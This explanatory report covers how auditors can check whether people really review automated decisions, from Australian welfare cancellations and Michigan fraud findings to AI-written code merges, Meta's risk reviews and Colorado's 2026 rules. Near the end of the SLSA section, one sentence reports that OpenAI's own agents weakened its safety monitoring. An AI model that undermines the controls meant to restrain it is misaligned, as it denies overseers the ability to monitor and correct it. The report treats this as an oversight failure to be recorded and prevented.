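This procedure followed the law until 8 April 2022, because under section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act the decision-maker "must" impose the penalty if the jobseeker had no reasonable excuse. From that date, an amendment changed "must" to "may", so someone also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response in that jobseeker's circumstances. In explaining the bill, the government gave the example of a person who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day.

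Nobody changed the software, and officers still decided only whether there was an excuse. By the time DEWR paused these cancellations on 4 July 2024, the agencies had unlawfully made 985 of them, affecting 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, but on average 16% of the people using the employment programme.

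### Why it took 27 months to stop

DEWR told the Ombudsman that the amendment was meant to reflect existing practice, so it hadn't planned any changes to its processes. Its policy team assumed that the lawyers drafting the amendment knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood the new wording.

In April 2021, Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, DEWR wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes. Services Australia raised no further concerns, but it had no record of how it had reached that position.

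The agencies' quality checks couldn't find the error because both agencies assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful. DEWR tested its software against its business rules, the written instructions for how the system should behave. Nobody had updated those rules for the new law, so the software passed.

External lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, 17 months after it began, while advising DEWR on another matter. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations almost four months later. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that DEWR had passed the risk on to jobseekers.

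In September 2024, DEWR paused a different kind of cancellation, for jobseekers who don't get back in touch with employment services within four weeks of being told to. The agencies still cancelled another 45 people's payments after the pause. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), from a government-commissioned review, found that DEWR lacked adequate controls to stop automated processing that conflicted with a new policy. Auditors should test whether software follows an order to stop, as they would test any other rule.

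### Compensation and the return of penalties

DEWR decided to compensate only people whose payments would have continued if someone had used the discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended immediate compensation in 651 cases, about two-thirds of the number of people affected. The lack of human judgement therefore probably changed the result for most of them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the compensation approach unfair because people who disagreed had to produce evidence about events up to three years earlier, even though the government had made the mistake.

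The government then announced $44 million to repair the system, largely for human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). On 26 October 2026, DEWR restarted the four-week cancellations and some suspensions for refusing work. Cancellations under section 42AF(2) remain paused. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the department's Secretary, Simon Duggan, said they would stay paused until the necessary safeguards were in place. The government has committed to human involvement in key parts of the process. DEWR expects to resume the remaining penalties in early 2027.

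Welfare and legal groups opposed the restart. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) quotes an estimate by Economic Justice Australia that the government had illegally cancelled payments to roughly 310,000 people. This estimate is the advocacy group's own and is far higher than the 964 people in the Ombudsman's finding. The groups also say that more than 80,000 payments were cancelled in one year under the rules now restored, so any legal fault in those rules would affect many more people than the fault in section 42AF(2).

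In the same 2022 act, Parliament also required DEWR's Secretary to set out digital protections for jobseekers. More than four years later, the protections are still in draft.

### A log that matches the software and breaks the law

Consider an invented log for one cancellation in 2023.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 10:05 | Provider reports third failure |
| 11:32 | Officer records: no reasonable excuse |
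| 11:32 | System cancels payment |

A rule replay using the software's rule would match every entry, and so would one using the approved business rules, because they had the same gap. This differs from a bank's unapproved change to a threshold, which makes the software differ from the approved rule. Here, the software and the approved rule both stayed the same when the law changed.

The officer's entry makes the gap harder to see because it records a real decision by a person who may have spent an hour on it. But because of a design failure, the officer answered only one of the two questions the law required.

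Deloitte found no evidence that the software had ever contained a step for discretion, or that anyone had switched one off. In two of three other faults it examined, the code worked as designed, but its designers had translated the policy wrongly. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) notes that the department has since replaced Deloitte's final report with corrected versions, the latest in February 2026. The Ombudsman's own investigation also found that the system left no room for discretion.

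### Tracing each legal duty to a step and a record

The check that would have caught the error starts from the text of the law. The auditor lists every judgement the law requires, then looks for the step where someone makes it and the record that the step leaves. For section 42AF(2) after April 2022, the result would be:

| Judgement the law requires | Step in the process | Record |
|---|---|---|
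| Has the person persistently failed to meet their obligations? | Provider reports, officer investigates | Recorded failure |
| Does the person have a reasonable excuse? | Officer decides | Officer's finding |
| Is cancellation the right response for this person? | None | None |

Words such as "may", "reasonable", "satisfied" and "appropriate" usually mark a judgement. The auditor should start with the law rather than the code. An auditor who checked whether the law allowed each coded rule could have approved the cancellation rule, because the law did allow cancellation, and would have missed the duty that had no code.

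The trace also has to continue when a case passes from one organisation to another. According to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025), Deloitte reviewed whether the rules in DEWR's software could be traced to law and policy. The review didn't cover Services Australia's systems or decisions made by people, and the missing judgement should have come between the officer's finding and the software's cancellation.

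Once the table is complete, the auditor can test the process by entering "no reasonable excuse" in a copy of the system and checking whether the payment stops before anyone has answered the third question. The auditor can also count how often officers find no excuse but leave the payment in place. If even 1% of jobseekers without an excuse deserved to keep their payment, the chance of finding no such case among 985 would be 0.99^985, or about 1 in 20,000, so a count of zero would be strong evidence that nobody was using the discretion.

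The Ombudsman's guidance says Australian courts haven't settled whether a decision-maker must exercise every discretion personally, and it advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating one. This uncertainty didn't affect the 985 cancellations, because neither the officer nor the software exercised any discretion.

A trace depends on reading the law correctly. DEWR's own staff might have filled in the third row with "no change to existing practice", so a lawyer who had no part in the amendment should interpret the law, and do so again whenever it changes. The trace also can't show that a new step is more than a formality. If DEWR adds a box marked "cancellation appropriate", an auditor will still need planted cases and careful re-reviews to find out whether officers think before ticking it.

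In Michigan, the same check would have started with intent, since fraud requires it. The step for establishing intent was a questionnaire, and for many people the only record was that they hadn't answered.

### People who never appeal

Organisations often use appeals to measure how good their decisions are. In Michigan, judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed, according to a state audit cited in Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), which calls this a 92% error rate. That rate covers only people who appealed. The state counted 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period that were resolved on appeal, about 7% of the total, and 62,784 without an appeal.

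| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Appealed fraud findings that judges overturned | 92% |
| Unappealed fraud findings that the agency later reversed | 70% |
| Findings overturned on appeal, as a share of all findings | About 7% |

The last row assumes that the 92% rate applies to all 4,955 appeals. The true error rate for all findings was probably about 72%, though an agency that wanted to look good could have reported the 7%, and its critics the 92%.

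Appeals can mislead in either direction, depending on who appeals. If *e* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *w* the share of wrong decisions that people appeal and *c* the share of correct decisions that they appeal, and if the judges are always right, then:

reversal rate = e × w ÷ [e × w + (1 − e) × c]

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions and 1,000 of them are wrong.

| Wrong decisions appealed | Correct decisions appealed | Reversal rate |
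|---|---|---|
| 20% (200) | 2% (180) | 53% |
| 5% (50) | 5% (450) | 10% |
| 1% (10) | 5% (450) | 2% |

The true error rate is 10% in every row. The situation in the last row is a real danger in public benefits, where the people most likely to be wronged may be the least able to object. The state auditor found that Michigan's agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014, so people couldn't appeal in time. Services Australia's cancellation letter gave no detailed reasons and mentioned the right to a review in small print at the end. In one of the four recorded investigations the Commonwealth Ombudsman watched, the officer imposed a penalty without offering a review.

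A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was careless, because people often bring new information to a hearing. Michigan's agency made this point about the year to September 2016, when judges reversed or modified 41% of its decisions of all kinds, not just fraud findings. That defence is weaker if the agency never asked for the information, or asked through an account the claimant no longer used.

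Appeals are more useful for finding the causes of errors than for measuring error rates. Services Australia's *Statement of Commitment learning from merits review* promises a legal review of every decision that the Administrative Review Tribunal changes. One successful appeal could reveal a fault affecting thousands of people, but only if one of them appeals and the tribunal addresses the fault.

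Checks that happen whether or not anyone objects avoid much of this bias. Services Australia officers investigated 18,170 reported failures by people in the Penalty Zone between April 2022 and July 2024, and rejected 27% of them after talking to the jobseeker. Common reasons included illness and confusion about the appointment. DEWR couldn't tell the Ombudsman how many provider decisions jobseekers had challenged, so a reversal rate based on challenges alone wasn't available.

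As with Cigna's denials, an auditor also needs a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed, and should contact the people affected as well as read their files. In Michigan, a file might have contained only an averaged wage and an unanswered questionnaire, and a second reader who saw nothing else could easily have confirmed the finding of fraud.

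## Software and product changes approved without human review

Code reviews usually leave a fuller record than benefit decisions, because the platform that stores the code also logs who approved each change. AI now writes much of the code, faster than people can read it. Logs from 2025 and 2026 show people reviewing a shrinking share of the code, and an auditor has to work out how much of this decline was deliberate.

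### How a change gets approved

To change a program, a developer submits a proposal, usually called a pull request. The platform displays the old and new code together. Other developers comment on particular lines, ask for corrections, and approve or reject the change. Someone then merges it into the main version. If an AI agent wrote the code, this review comes after any prompts the developer answered while the agent was working.

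The review rule is usually a setting on the platform, which typically blocks a merge until one person other than the author has approved it. Many organisations allow exceptions. For example, a bot that updates outside software components may merge its own changes, and an administrator may merge an urgent repair at night without waiting for a reviewer. When an administrator overrides the rule, the log should show who did it, when, and for which change. GitHub, a widely used platform, records this as a policy override.

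A merge with no human reviewer follows the rules at the software company StrongDM but breaks them at Debian, an open-source operating system. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) quotes an instruction that StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Debian's guidelines require human review of every change.

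### Sorting merged changes into four groups

An auditor should start from the code's commit history, because a list of pull requests omits changes that someone committed directly. Replaying the review rules on that history then shows which changes needed a review, and the logged approvals and overrides help sort those changes.

| Group | Evidence | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | An approved exception covers this account and this kind of change | Accepting everything a bot merged, including changes outside its task |
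| Bypassed | A review was due, but the log has an override or no valid approval | Accepting "emergency" as a reason without checking that the policy allows it |
| Approved unread | There is a valid approval, but other evidence that the reviewer didn't examine the change | Putting every approval without a comment here |
| Reviewed | There is a valid approval and evidence that the reviewer examined the change | Counting comments by the author or by an AI tool |

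A valid approval has to cover the final version. Suppose a developer gets approval for ten lines, adds 200 more and merges them all. If the platform keeps the old approval, the log shows an approved change although nobody reviewed most of it.

Approvals given without reading the change are the hardest to tell from real reviews. A written comment is useful evidence that the reviewer read the change, but a careful reviewer may have nothing to say about a correct one. Minimum review times can help, as with Cigna's claims, if the log records when the reviewer opened the change. Many studies have only the time between submission and review, which includes waiting.

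*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a longer time before review can be a misleading sign of care. The study covered 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes by AI agents. Between the earlier and later halves of their reviews, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but the approval rate also rose, from 30% to 37%. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. The researchers think reviewers had longer queues and were approving more out of habit, though they can't rule out that the agents' code had improved.

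An auditor can also ask people to explain what they approved. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes this for AI companies. Auditors would choose a piece of work and question the people responsible at short notice, without letting them use AI to answer. If a quarter of all work would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits. The method is untested, but an auditor could try a smaller version on recent approvals that have no comments. The questions should come soon after the approval, since even a careful reviewer forgets details.

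### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 196,212 pull requests and logs from the AI tools.

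The researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI. To allow for company-wide trends, they also looked at colleagues whose AI use didn't change over the same months. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment.

Monthly output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The researchers' main estimate is that developers' own use of AI multiplied their output by about 1.46. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and the researchers can't tell how much of it came from AI. The median change also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

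Pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with written human comments fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without a comment stayed at around half.

These percentages don't show the growth in volume. The table shows what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, assuming the earlier percentages apply to early 2025.

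| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes with no human review rose ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while their approvals without a comment roughly doubled. This suggests that the company's capacity for detailed review was fairly fixed, and that most of the extra changes got a quick approval or no human review.

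The company's waiting times could have misled managers. In 2025 the slowest tenth of changes took 66 hours or more from first commit (the first saved piece of work) to completion, and this figure then fell because fewer changes went through detailed review. For changes with written human comments, the equivalent figure was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase.

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, so a rise in reverts can be a sign of poor quality. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that the measure misses many defects and long-term maintenance problems. They also estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. They couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones written by AI.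 Reverts also depend on someone noticing a fault, which may take longer when fewer people read the code.

Late in the study, the company began letting AI review and automatically approve changes, so some of the 32% of changes without human review were probably exempt by design. Those made before that policy may not have required human review, or people may have skipped it. The researchers advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go without human review and to monitor what people no longer read.

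Reviewers elsewhere also report doing less than they would like. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company. About 35% of those asked said that at least half the time they didn't review a change as thoroughly as they wanted. Compared with before AI-assisted coding, 47% said this happened more often and 19% less often. Another 15% said that at least half the time, changes they had wanted to review were merged without their review, with no clear sign that this had become more common. Only about 9% of the people invited took part, and overloaded reviewers may have been more likely to respond.

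Developers who used AI to review code reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because the busiest reviewers were the most likely to try it.

### AI-written changes in open-source projects

Open-source code and reviews are public, so researchers can study them without a company's permission. Estimates of how many AI-written changes go unreviewed vary widely. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the changes in its sample. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), 11% had no human comment. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share merged with no human review fell from over 50% to about 14% in less than a year.

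The studies counted different things. (Stars, in the table, are a rough measure of a project's popularity on GitHub.)

| Study | AI-written changes included | What counted as unreviewed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | 33,596 changes in projects with at least 100 stars | No recorded review by a person or AI | 61% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged changes | No human review | Over 50% in mid-2025, about 14% by early 2026 |
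| Bodkin and colleagues | Merged changes with signs of AI use, in AI projects | No formal review by a person other than the author | Roughly 28% |
| *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* | 11,048 merged or rejected changes in projects with at least 500 stars | No human comment | 11% |

Whether a change is reviewed seems to depend more on the type of project than on whether AI wrote the code. In projects with both AI-written and human-written changes, Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 29% of the AI-written changes and 35% of the human-written ones. Their figures imply that a person helped review 30% of the AI-written changes and 31% of the human-written ones.

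In those projects, about a quarter of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% for human-written changes. An auditor who counted every human comment as a review would overstate how much of the AI's code people had assessed.

Researchers also have to decide whether a developer who asks an agent to write a change can count as its reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40% of agent-written changes, that developer was the only one who had examined the change. Agent-written changes get independent review more often than human-written ones if the developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less often if the developer counts as the author.

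A missing review can also mean that the developer read the code before submitting it, in an editor that leaves no public record. A change that no person reviewed may also never be merged into the program. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that projects merged 45% of the agent-written changes that only AI tools had reviewed, compared with 68% of those that only people had reviewed. An auditor interested in what customers received should count only merged changes.

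Accounts that use automation to submit many changes get the least human review. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that merged at least 300 changes in a quarter. The share of these accounts' changes that a human reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Some of the accounts may have had approved exceptions, but this is hard to establish from public data.

Even reviewed changes now receive fewer human comments for their size. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-written changes and 46% for others. Reviewers may be paying less attention, but AI may also use more lines for the same task, which would lower the comment rate even if reviewers' effort stayed the same.

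### Human and AI review at AI companies

In March 2026, Anthropic launched Code Review, a tool that uses several AI agents to examine each pull request. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, 16% of its own pull requests got substantive review comments before it used the tool, and 54% did afterwards. The company's code output per engineer had tripled in a year, and it said that customers' developers were skimming many changes.

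The two percentages may not measure the same thing. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* describes the 16% as comments from human reviewers, while the 54% seems to include the tool's comments. If so, Anthropic could have reported 54% even if its engineers had stopped commenting, so the increase doesn't show that people were reviewing more. An auditor would need separate figures for changes with comments from people, from AI and from both.

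Anthropic's *Code Review*, the tool's documentation, says that the tool's findings neither approve nor block a change. The announcement leaves approval to people, so each merged change should have a human approval as well as any comments from the tool. That approval might still be a rubber stamp if the engineer checks only whether the tool found a problem. The company could test for this by planting errors that it knows the tool misses.

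Some staff at AI companies say they read little code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code anymore. They also cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who described Anthropic as at a stage where automatic reviews safeguard the process and people step in only for exceptions. These are personal accounts, so they don't show how many changes each company merges unread.

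Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its AI model Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development work. "Leading" means that the AI completes most of the task while a person supervises it and approves the results. This definition doesn't require the person to understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues say no leading AI company publishes a measure of whether its staff understand what its AI agents produce.

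### Meta's automated risk assessments

Meta has automated decisions about products as well as code. Before it launches a new feature on Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp, it assesses risks such as harm to privacy or to children. People used to do nearly all of these assessments. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported from internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90% of them.

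Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision lists the risks and what the team must do about them. Before launch, the team itself confirms that it has met those requirements.

People would still review some projects, including those that involved new risks or where the team wanted more feedback. But human review would no longer be the default, and the product team would decide whether to ask for it. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and keeping human experts for "novel and complex issues", but the documents showed that it was considering automating reviews that covered AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Decisions about products and data in the European Union would stay with Meta's Irish headquarters.

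Because Meta chose this policy and announced it internally, the automated approvals are exemptions by design. The questionnaire is a weak point because the team that wants to launch the product supplies the answers that determine the result. If a team wrongly answers that a feature won't affect children, a rule replay will still show the approval as correct. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, told Allyn and Bond that the company judges product teams partly on how fast they launch, and that some past self-assessments had become box-checking exercises. An auditor should have someone outside the team use the design documents to complete the questionnaire again for a random sample of projects, then compare the answers.

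Meta said it audits the automated decisions on projects that people don't assess. It gave Allyn and Bond no sample size or error rate, so outsiders can't judge how well those audits work. Canada's immigration department at least published an agreement rate for the early years of its visa system.

Meta described a broader version of the programme in March 2026. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026), the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, wrote that AI usually does a first pass while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new and high-impact problems. Protti added that Meta does tens of thousands of reviews a year and wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default".

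Protti doesn't specify whether experts check every result or only a sample. If they check only a sample, the rest are exempt from review, and the audit results become the main evidence that the exemption is safe.

### Making a gap in enforcement visible

A company may have a sound review rule that was turned off when a change was released. Suppose an administrator turns off required approvals on Tuesday to get a release out, then turns them back on. An auditor who checks the settings on Friday will find the rule in place.

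SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for recording how an organisation made its software, so that customers can check it. *Source*, the part of SLSA that covers changes to code, has a requirement called continuity. For each control that an organisation claims to enforce, the record must show the revision (saved version) since which it has enforced that control without a break. If anyone adds a revision while the control is off, the organisation must restart continuity from a later revision.

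| Day | Revisions added | Required review | Unbroken enforcement starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 101 to 140 | On | 101 |
| Tuesday | 141 to 143 | Off | None |
| Wednesday | 144 to 150 | On | 144 |

The three revisions from Tuesday may be harmless, and someone can still review them, but the organisation can no longer claim that it has enforced review since revision 101. The platform must also create the evidence when each change happens, so the gap is harder to fill afterwards. A record like this would have shown when TD Bank's "temporary" shutdown of monitoring scenarios began.

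At the highest of its four levels, SLSA requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch, such as the main version of the code. The two can include the person who submits the change but not an AI reviewer. If a developer submits code written by an agent, another person still has to review it, regardless of whether the developer counts as its author or its reviewer.

Under SLSA, an organisation can give a trusted robot, such as Dependabot, which updates software components, a permanent exception to a policy. The robot must have a clearly defined task, and no single person can have control over its identity or code. SLSA has no similar exception for emergencies, so an urgent merge without a second person would break the two-person requirement even if company policy allowed it. A company that wants an unbroken record of compliance needs a second reviewer on call.

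Continuity shows that the platform enforced the rule, but a reviewer can satisfy the rule by approving everything unread. Continuity also covers only the controls the organisation includes in its claims. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had weakened its safety monitoring, a gap that was neither an approved exemption nor a reviewer's lapse. Software shouldn't have permission to change the controls meant to restrain it, and a separate system should record when those controls are running.

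## What Colorado and a Dutch court accept as proof of human review

Software companies that follow SLSA keep evidence of human review voluntarily. From 2027, companies that use software to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home in Colorado will have a legal reason to keep it. If the person making the decision saw the software's score, the state will presume that the score influenced the decision unless the company can produce evidence that it didn't. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled against Uber partly because the company couldn't show what its human reviewers had contributed.

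### Which decisions Colorado's law covers

Colorado's governor signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026. The law covers software that uses personal data to make, guide or assist decisions about people's access to education, jobs, housing, financial services, insurance, healthcare and essential government services (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). It replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect.

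Most of the law's duties apply only if the software "materially influences" a decision. Under the definition quoted in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the software's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people.

In August 2026 the department proposed two standards for deciding what counts as trivial. Suppose an employer gives an AI score 20% of the weight and an interview 80%. Under the first standard, the interview's greater weight wouldn't by itself make the score trivial. Under the second, it might, because the interview is independent information that played a much larger role. The department chose the second standard for its October draft, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a U.S. Chamber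 of Commerce submission (Crenshaw, 2026).

### The presumption and how to rebut it

Colorado's attorney general adopted the final rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the main provisions. The rules presume that software materially influences a decision if it produces "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and the company reviews that output before or during the decision.

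The August proposal had a further condition, that the outcome had to be consistent with the software's output. Staney's account of the adopted rule doesn't include this condition. Instead, it lists a decision that departed from the output among the evidence that a company can use to rebut the presumption. The full list is:

- **Other information:** the person deciding independently reviewed or analysed substantial information apart from the software's output.
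- **Time:** the person had "the time reasonably necessary" to do this.
- **Authority:** the person had the power to carry out their own review.
- **Expertise:** the person knew enough about the subject.
- **Departure from the output:** the company made a decision that was inconsistent with what the software produced.

Neither of the August standards mentioned time. Adding it makes workload evidence useful, as it was in the case of Cigna's doctors. If a recruiter decides on 400 applicants in a 40-hour week, each applicant gets at most six minutes on average, so the company's staffing figures would disprove a claim that each got a half-hour review.

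A fixed cut-off can also help a company. The first August standard let a company rebut the presumption by showing that it based the decision on a documented and consistently applied factor, such as a minimum school grade. Crenshaw says the October draft also recognised consistently applied cut-offs. A rule replay would be good evidence of consistency, but it would also show that software rejected some people without anyone considering their circumstances. A company can therefore prove that a score had no influence without proving that a person reviewed the decision.

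### The hiring manager who saw the score

In an example in the adopted rules, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The rules still presume that the score had a material influence, because the manager saw it while deciding. The manager can probably rebut this with evidence of the review. In a variant, the manager relies only on a ranked list and hires the top candidate, so the company has no evidence to rebut the presumption.

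The hiring software's log could be identical in both cases. The table adds invented details to show what would separate them.

| Evidence | Manager who interviewed | Manager who took the top name |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring software's log | Score viewed, candidate selected | Score viewed, candidate selected |
| Work samples | Opened for all five candidates | Never opened |
| Interviews | Five sets of notes, dated before the decision | None |
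| Time spent | Nine hours over two weeks | Three minutes |
| Presumption | Probably rebutted | Stands |

If the first manager had thrown away the notes and kept no other evidence, the company would be no better off than in the second case. The company has the burden of proof, so it loses when nobody can tell whether a review was real.

Interview notes show that the manager looked at other information, but they don't show that the score had no effect. A manager who knows that a candidate scored 92 may ask easier questions. The first August standard included a judgement that the manager recorded before seeing the score, which is stronger evidence on this point. The second standard did not list such a judgement, although a company could presumably still offer one.

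The interviews also provide little evidence about applicants who weren't interviewed. In an example from the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, an employer uses software to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview. Careful interviews with those ten can't show that anyone considered the other 77. An auditor should therefore ask for evidence about the people the company rejected at each stage, starting with the first.

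### What a company owes if the presumption stands

The presumption helps decide whether the law's duties apply. A company that can't rebut it hasn't necessarily done anything wrong, and it could decide not to try. It would then have to give people the notices and rights that the law requires. Staney reports these deadlines from the adopted rules:

1. The company must explain the software's role to a rejected applicant within 30 days.
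2. If the applicant asks for more information, the company has 15 days to provide it.
3. If the applicant asks for a human review, the company must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. AI may not assist.

The August draft describes this review in detail, and the adopted version may differ. Where feasible, the reviewer should be someone who didn't make the original decision and doesn't work under the person who did. The reviewer also needs relevant training and protection from retaliation. The company would have to keep a record of:

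- the reviewer's identity, authority and training;
- when the review took place;
- the primary evidence available to the reviewer;
- the reviewer's access to information about how the software works and its limits;
- whether the reviewer approved, modified or overrode the output;
- a written justification.

This record is much fuller than a name and the word "approved", but a reviewer may not have read the evidence that was *available*. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the rules, graduate student Kerry Thornhill asked for records of what reviewers actually considered. The August draft partly meets this request by requiring the reply to the applicant to list the factors the reviewer considered and give reasons specific to the evidence.

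The review can be narrow. In one August example, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer confirms the refusal after checking that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold. This is enough under the draft, even without any review of the underlying evidence. In another example, a landlord's software counts rental violations against a tenant who had been cleared of them. The software never had that information, so checking it wouldn't help, and the reviewer has to read the tenant's evidence.

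### Refusing a human review

Colorado's law gives people a right to human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules specify when a company can decline a request.

Under the August draft, whether a human review is reasonable depends on factors such as the harm to the person, whether that harm is reversible, the cost of the review and whether qualified reviewers are available. The company has to prove with specific evidence that a review would be unreasonable. If the person faces a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing, the draft presumes that a review is reasonable.

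A company that declines a review would therefore need a defensible reason. An auditor could then tell a refused review from one that staff forgot, provided the company wrote down the reason at the time.

### A law in force that nobody can yet enforce

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, 43 days after the attorney general adopted the rules. Formal rulemaking began on 11 August and comments closed on 26 October, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. On 3 December Staney described the rules as adopted but not yet final.

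Enforcement is on hold because of a lawsuit by the AI company xAI. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that xAI sued in April 2026 over the earlier law. According to Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, the attorney general agreed on 27 April to suspend enforcement, before the legislature passed the replacement law. Staney reports that a court order now prevents enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

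Even then, only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. For at least three years, companies must keep the records they need to show compliance, so the evidence they collect in January could still matter after the lawsuit ends.

### Objections from businesses and consumer groups

Crenshaw argued that the October draft confused correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the software would trigger the presumption, so accurate software would make a company look more dependent on it. He also warned that companies would have less reason to pay for human review if it didn't take them outside the law's scope.

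The first point is right that a reviewer can agree with software after careful study or without reading anything, and the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts has the same ambiguity. But the presumption leaves open which happened and puts the burden of evidence on the company, which knows far more about its reviewers than a rejected applicant does. If the adopted rule no longer requires the outcome to match the software's output, it also no longer singles out reviewers who agree.

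Crenshaw's second point is harder to answer. A company may find it cheaper to send the notices for every decision than to document thousands of careful reviews, and could then do fewer of them. People would still have a right to request a review afterwards, but the Michigan fraud cases showed how few may do so.

Industry groups also want some software left out of the law. In its *Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Draft Rules September 3 2026* (2026), the US securities industry association SIFMA says that using automation to pick out accounts or applications for human review shouldn't count as materially influencing the human decision. The law's text, as published by the Colorado General Assembly, already excludes administrative routing and customer service triage from its definition of a consequential decision, unless they materially influence a person's access to a service.

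Whether SIFMA's request is reasonable depends on what happens to the cases the software doesn't pick out. If staff eventually decide all of them, the sorting mainly affects their order and waiting time. If the software rejects them, it has made those decisions, and a rule that applied only to decisions made by staff would miss them.

Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that tech, banking and other business groups also complained of a tight deadline. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months. The department had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw noted that such a statement doesn't bind later decisions.

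In a joint comment, EPIC, a privacy organisation, the Consumer Federation of America, and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, welcomed the draft rules as a step forward but said that many provisions would let companies keep avoiding responsibility for harm. The second standard may be one such provision, because a company could argue that a score was trivial whenever it had a larger amount of other information.

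### Uber's fraud reviewers in Kraków

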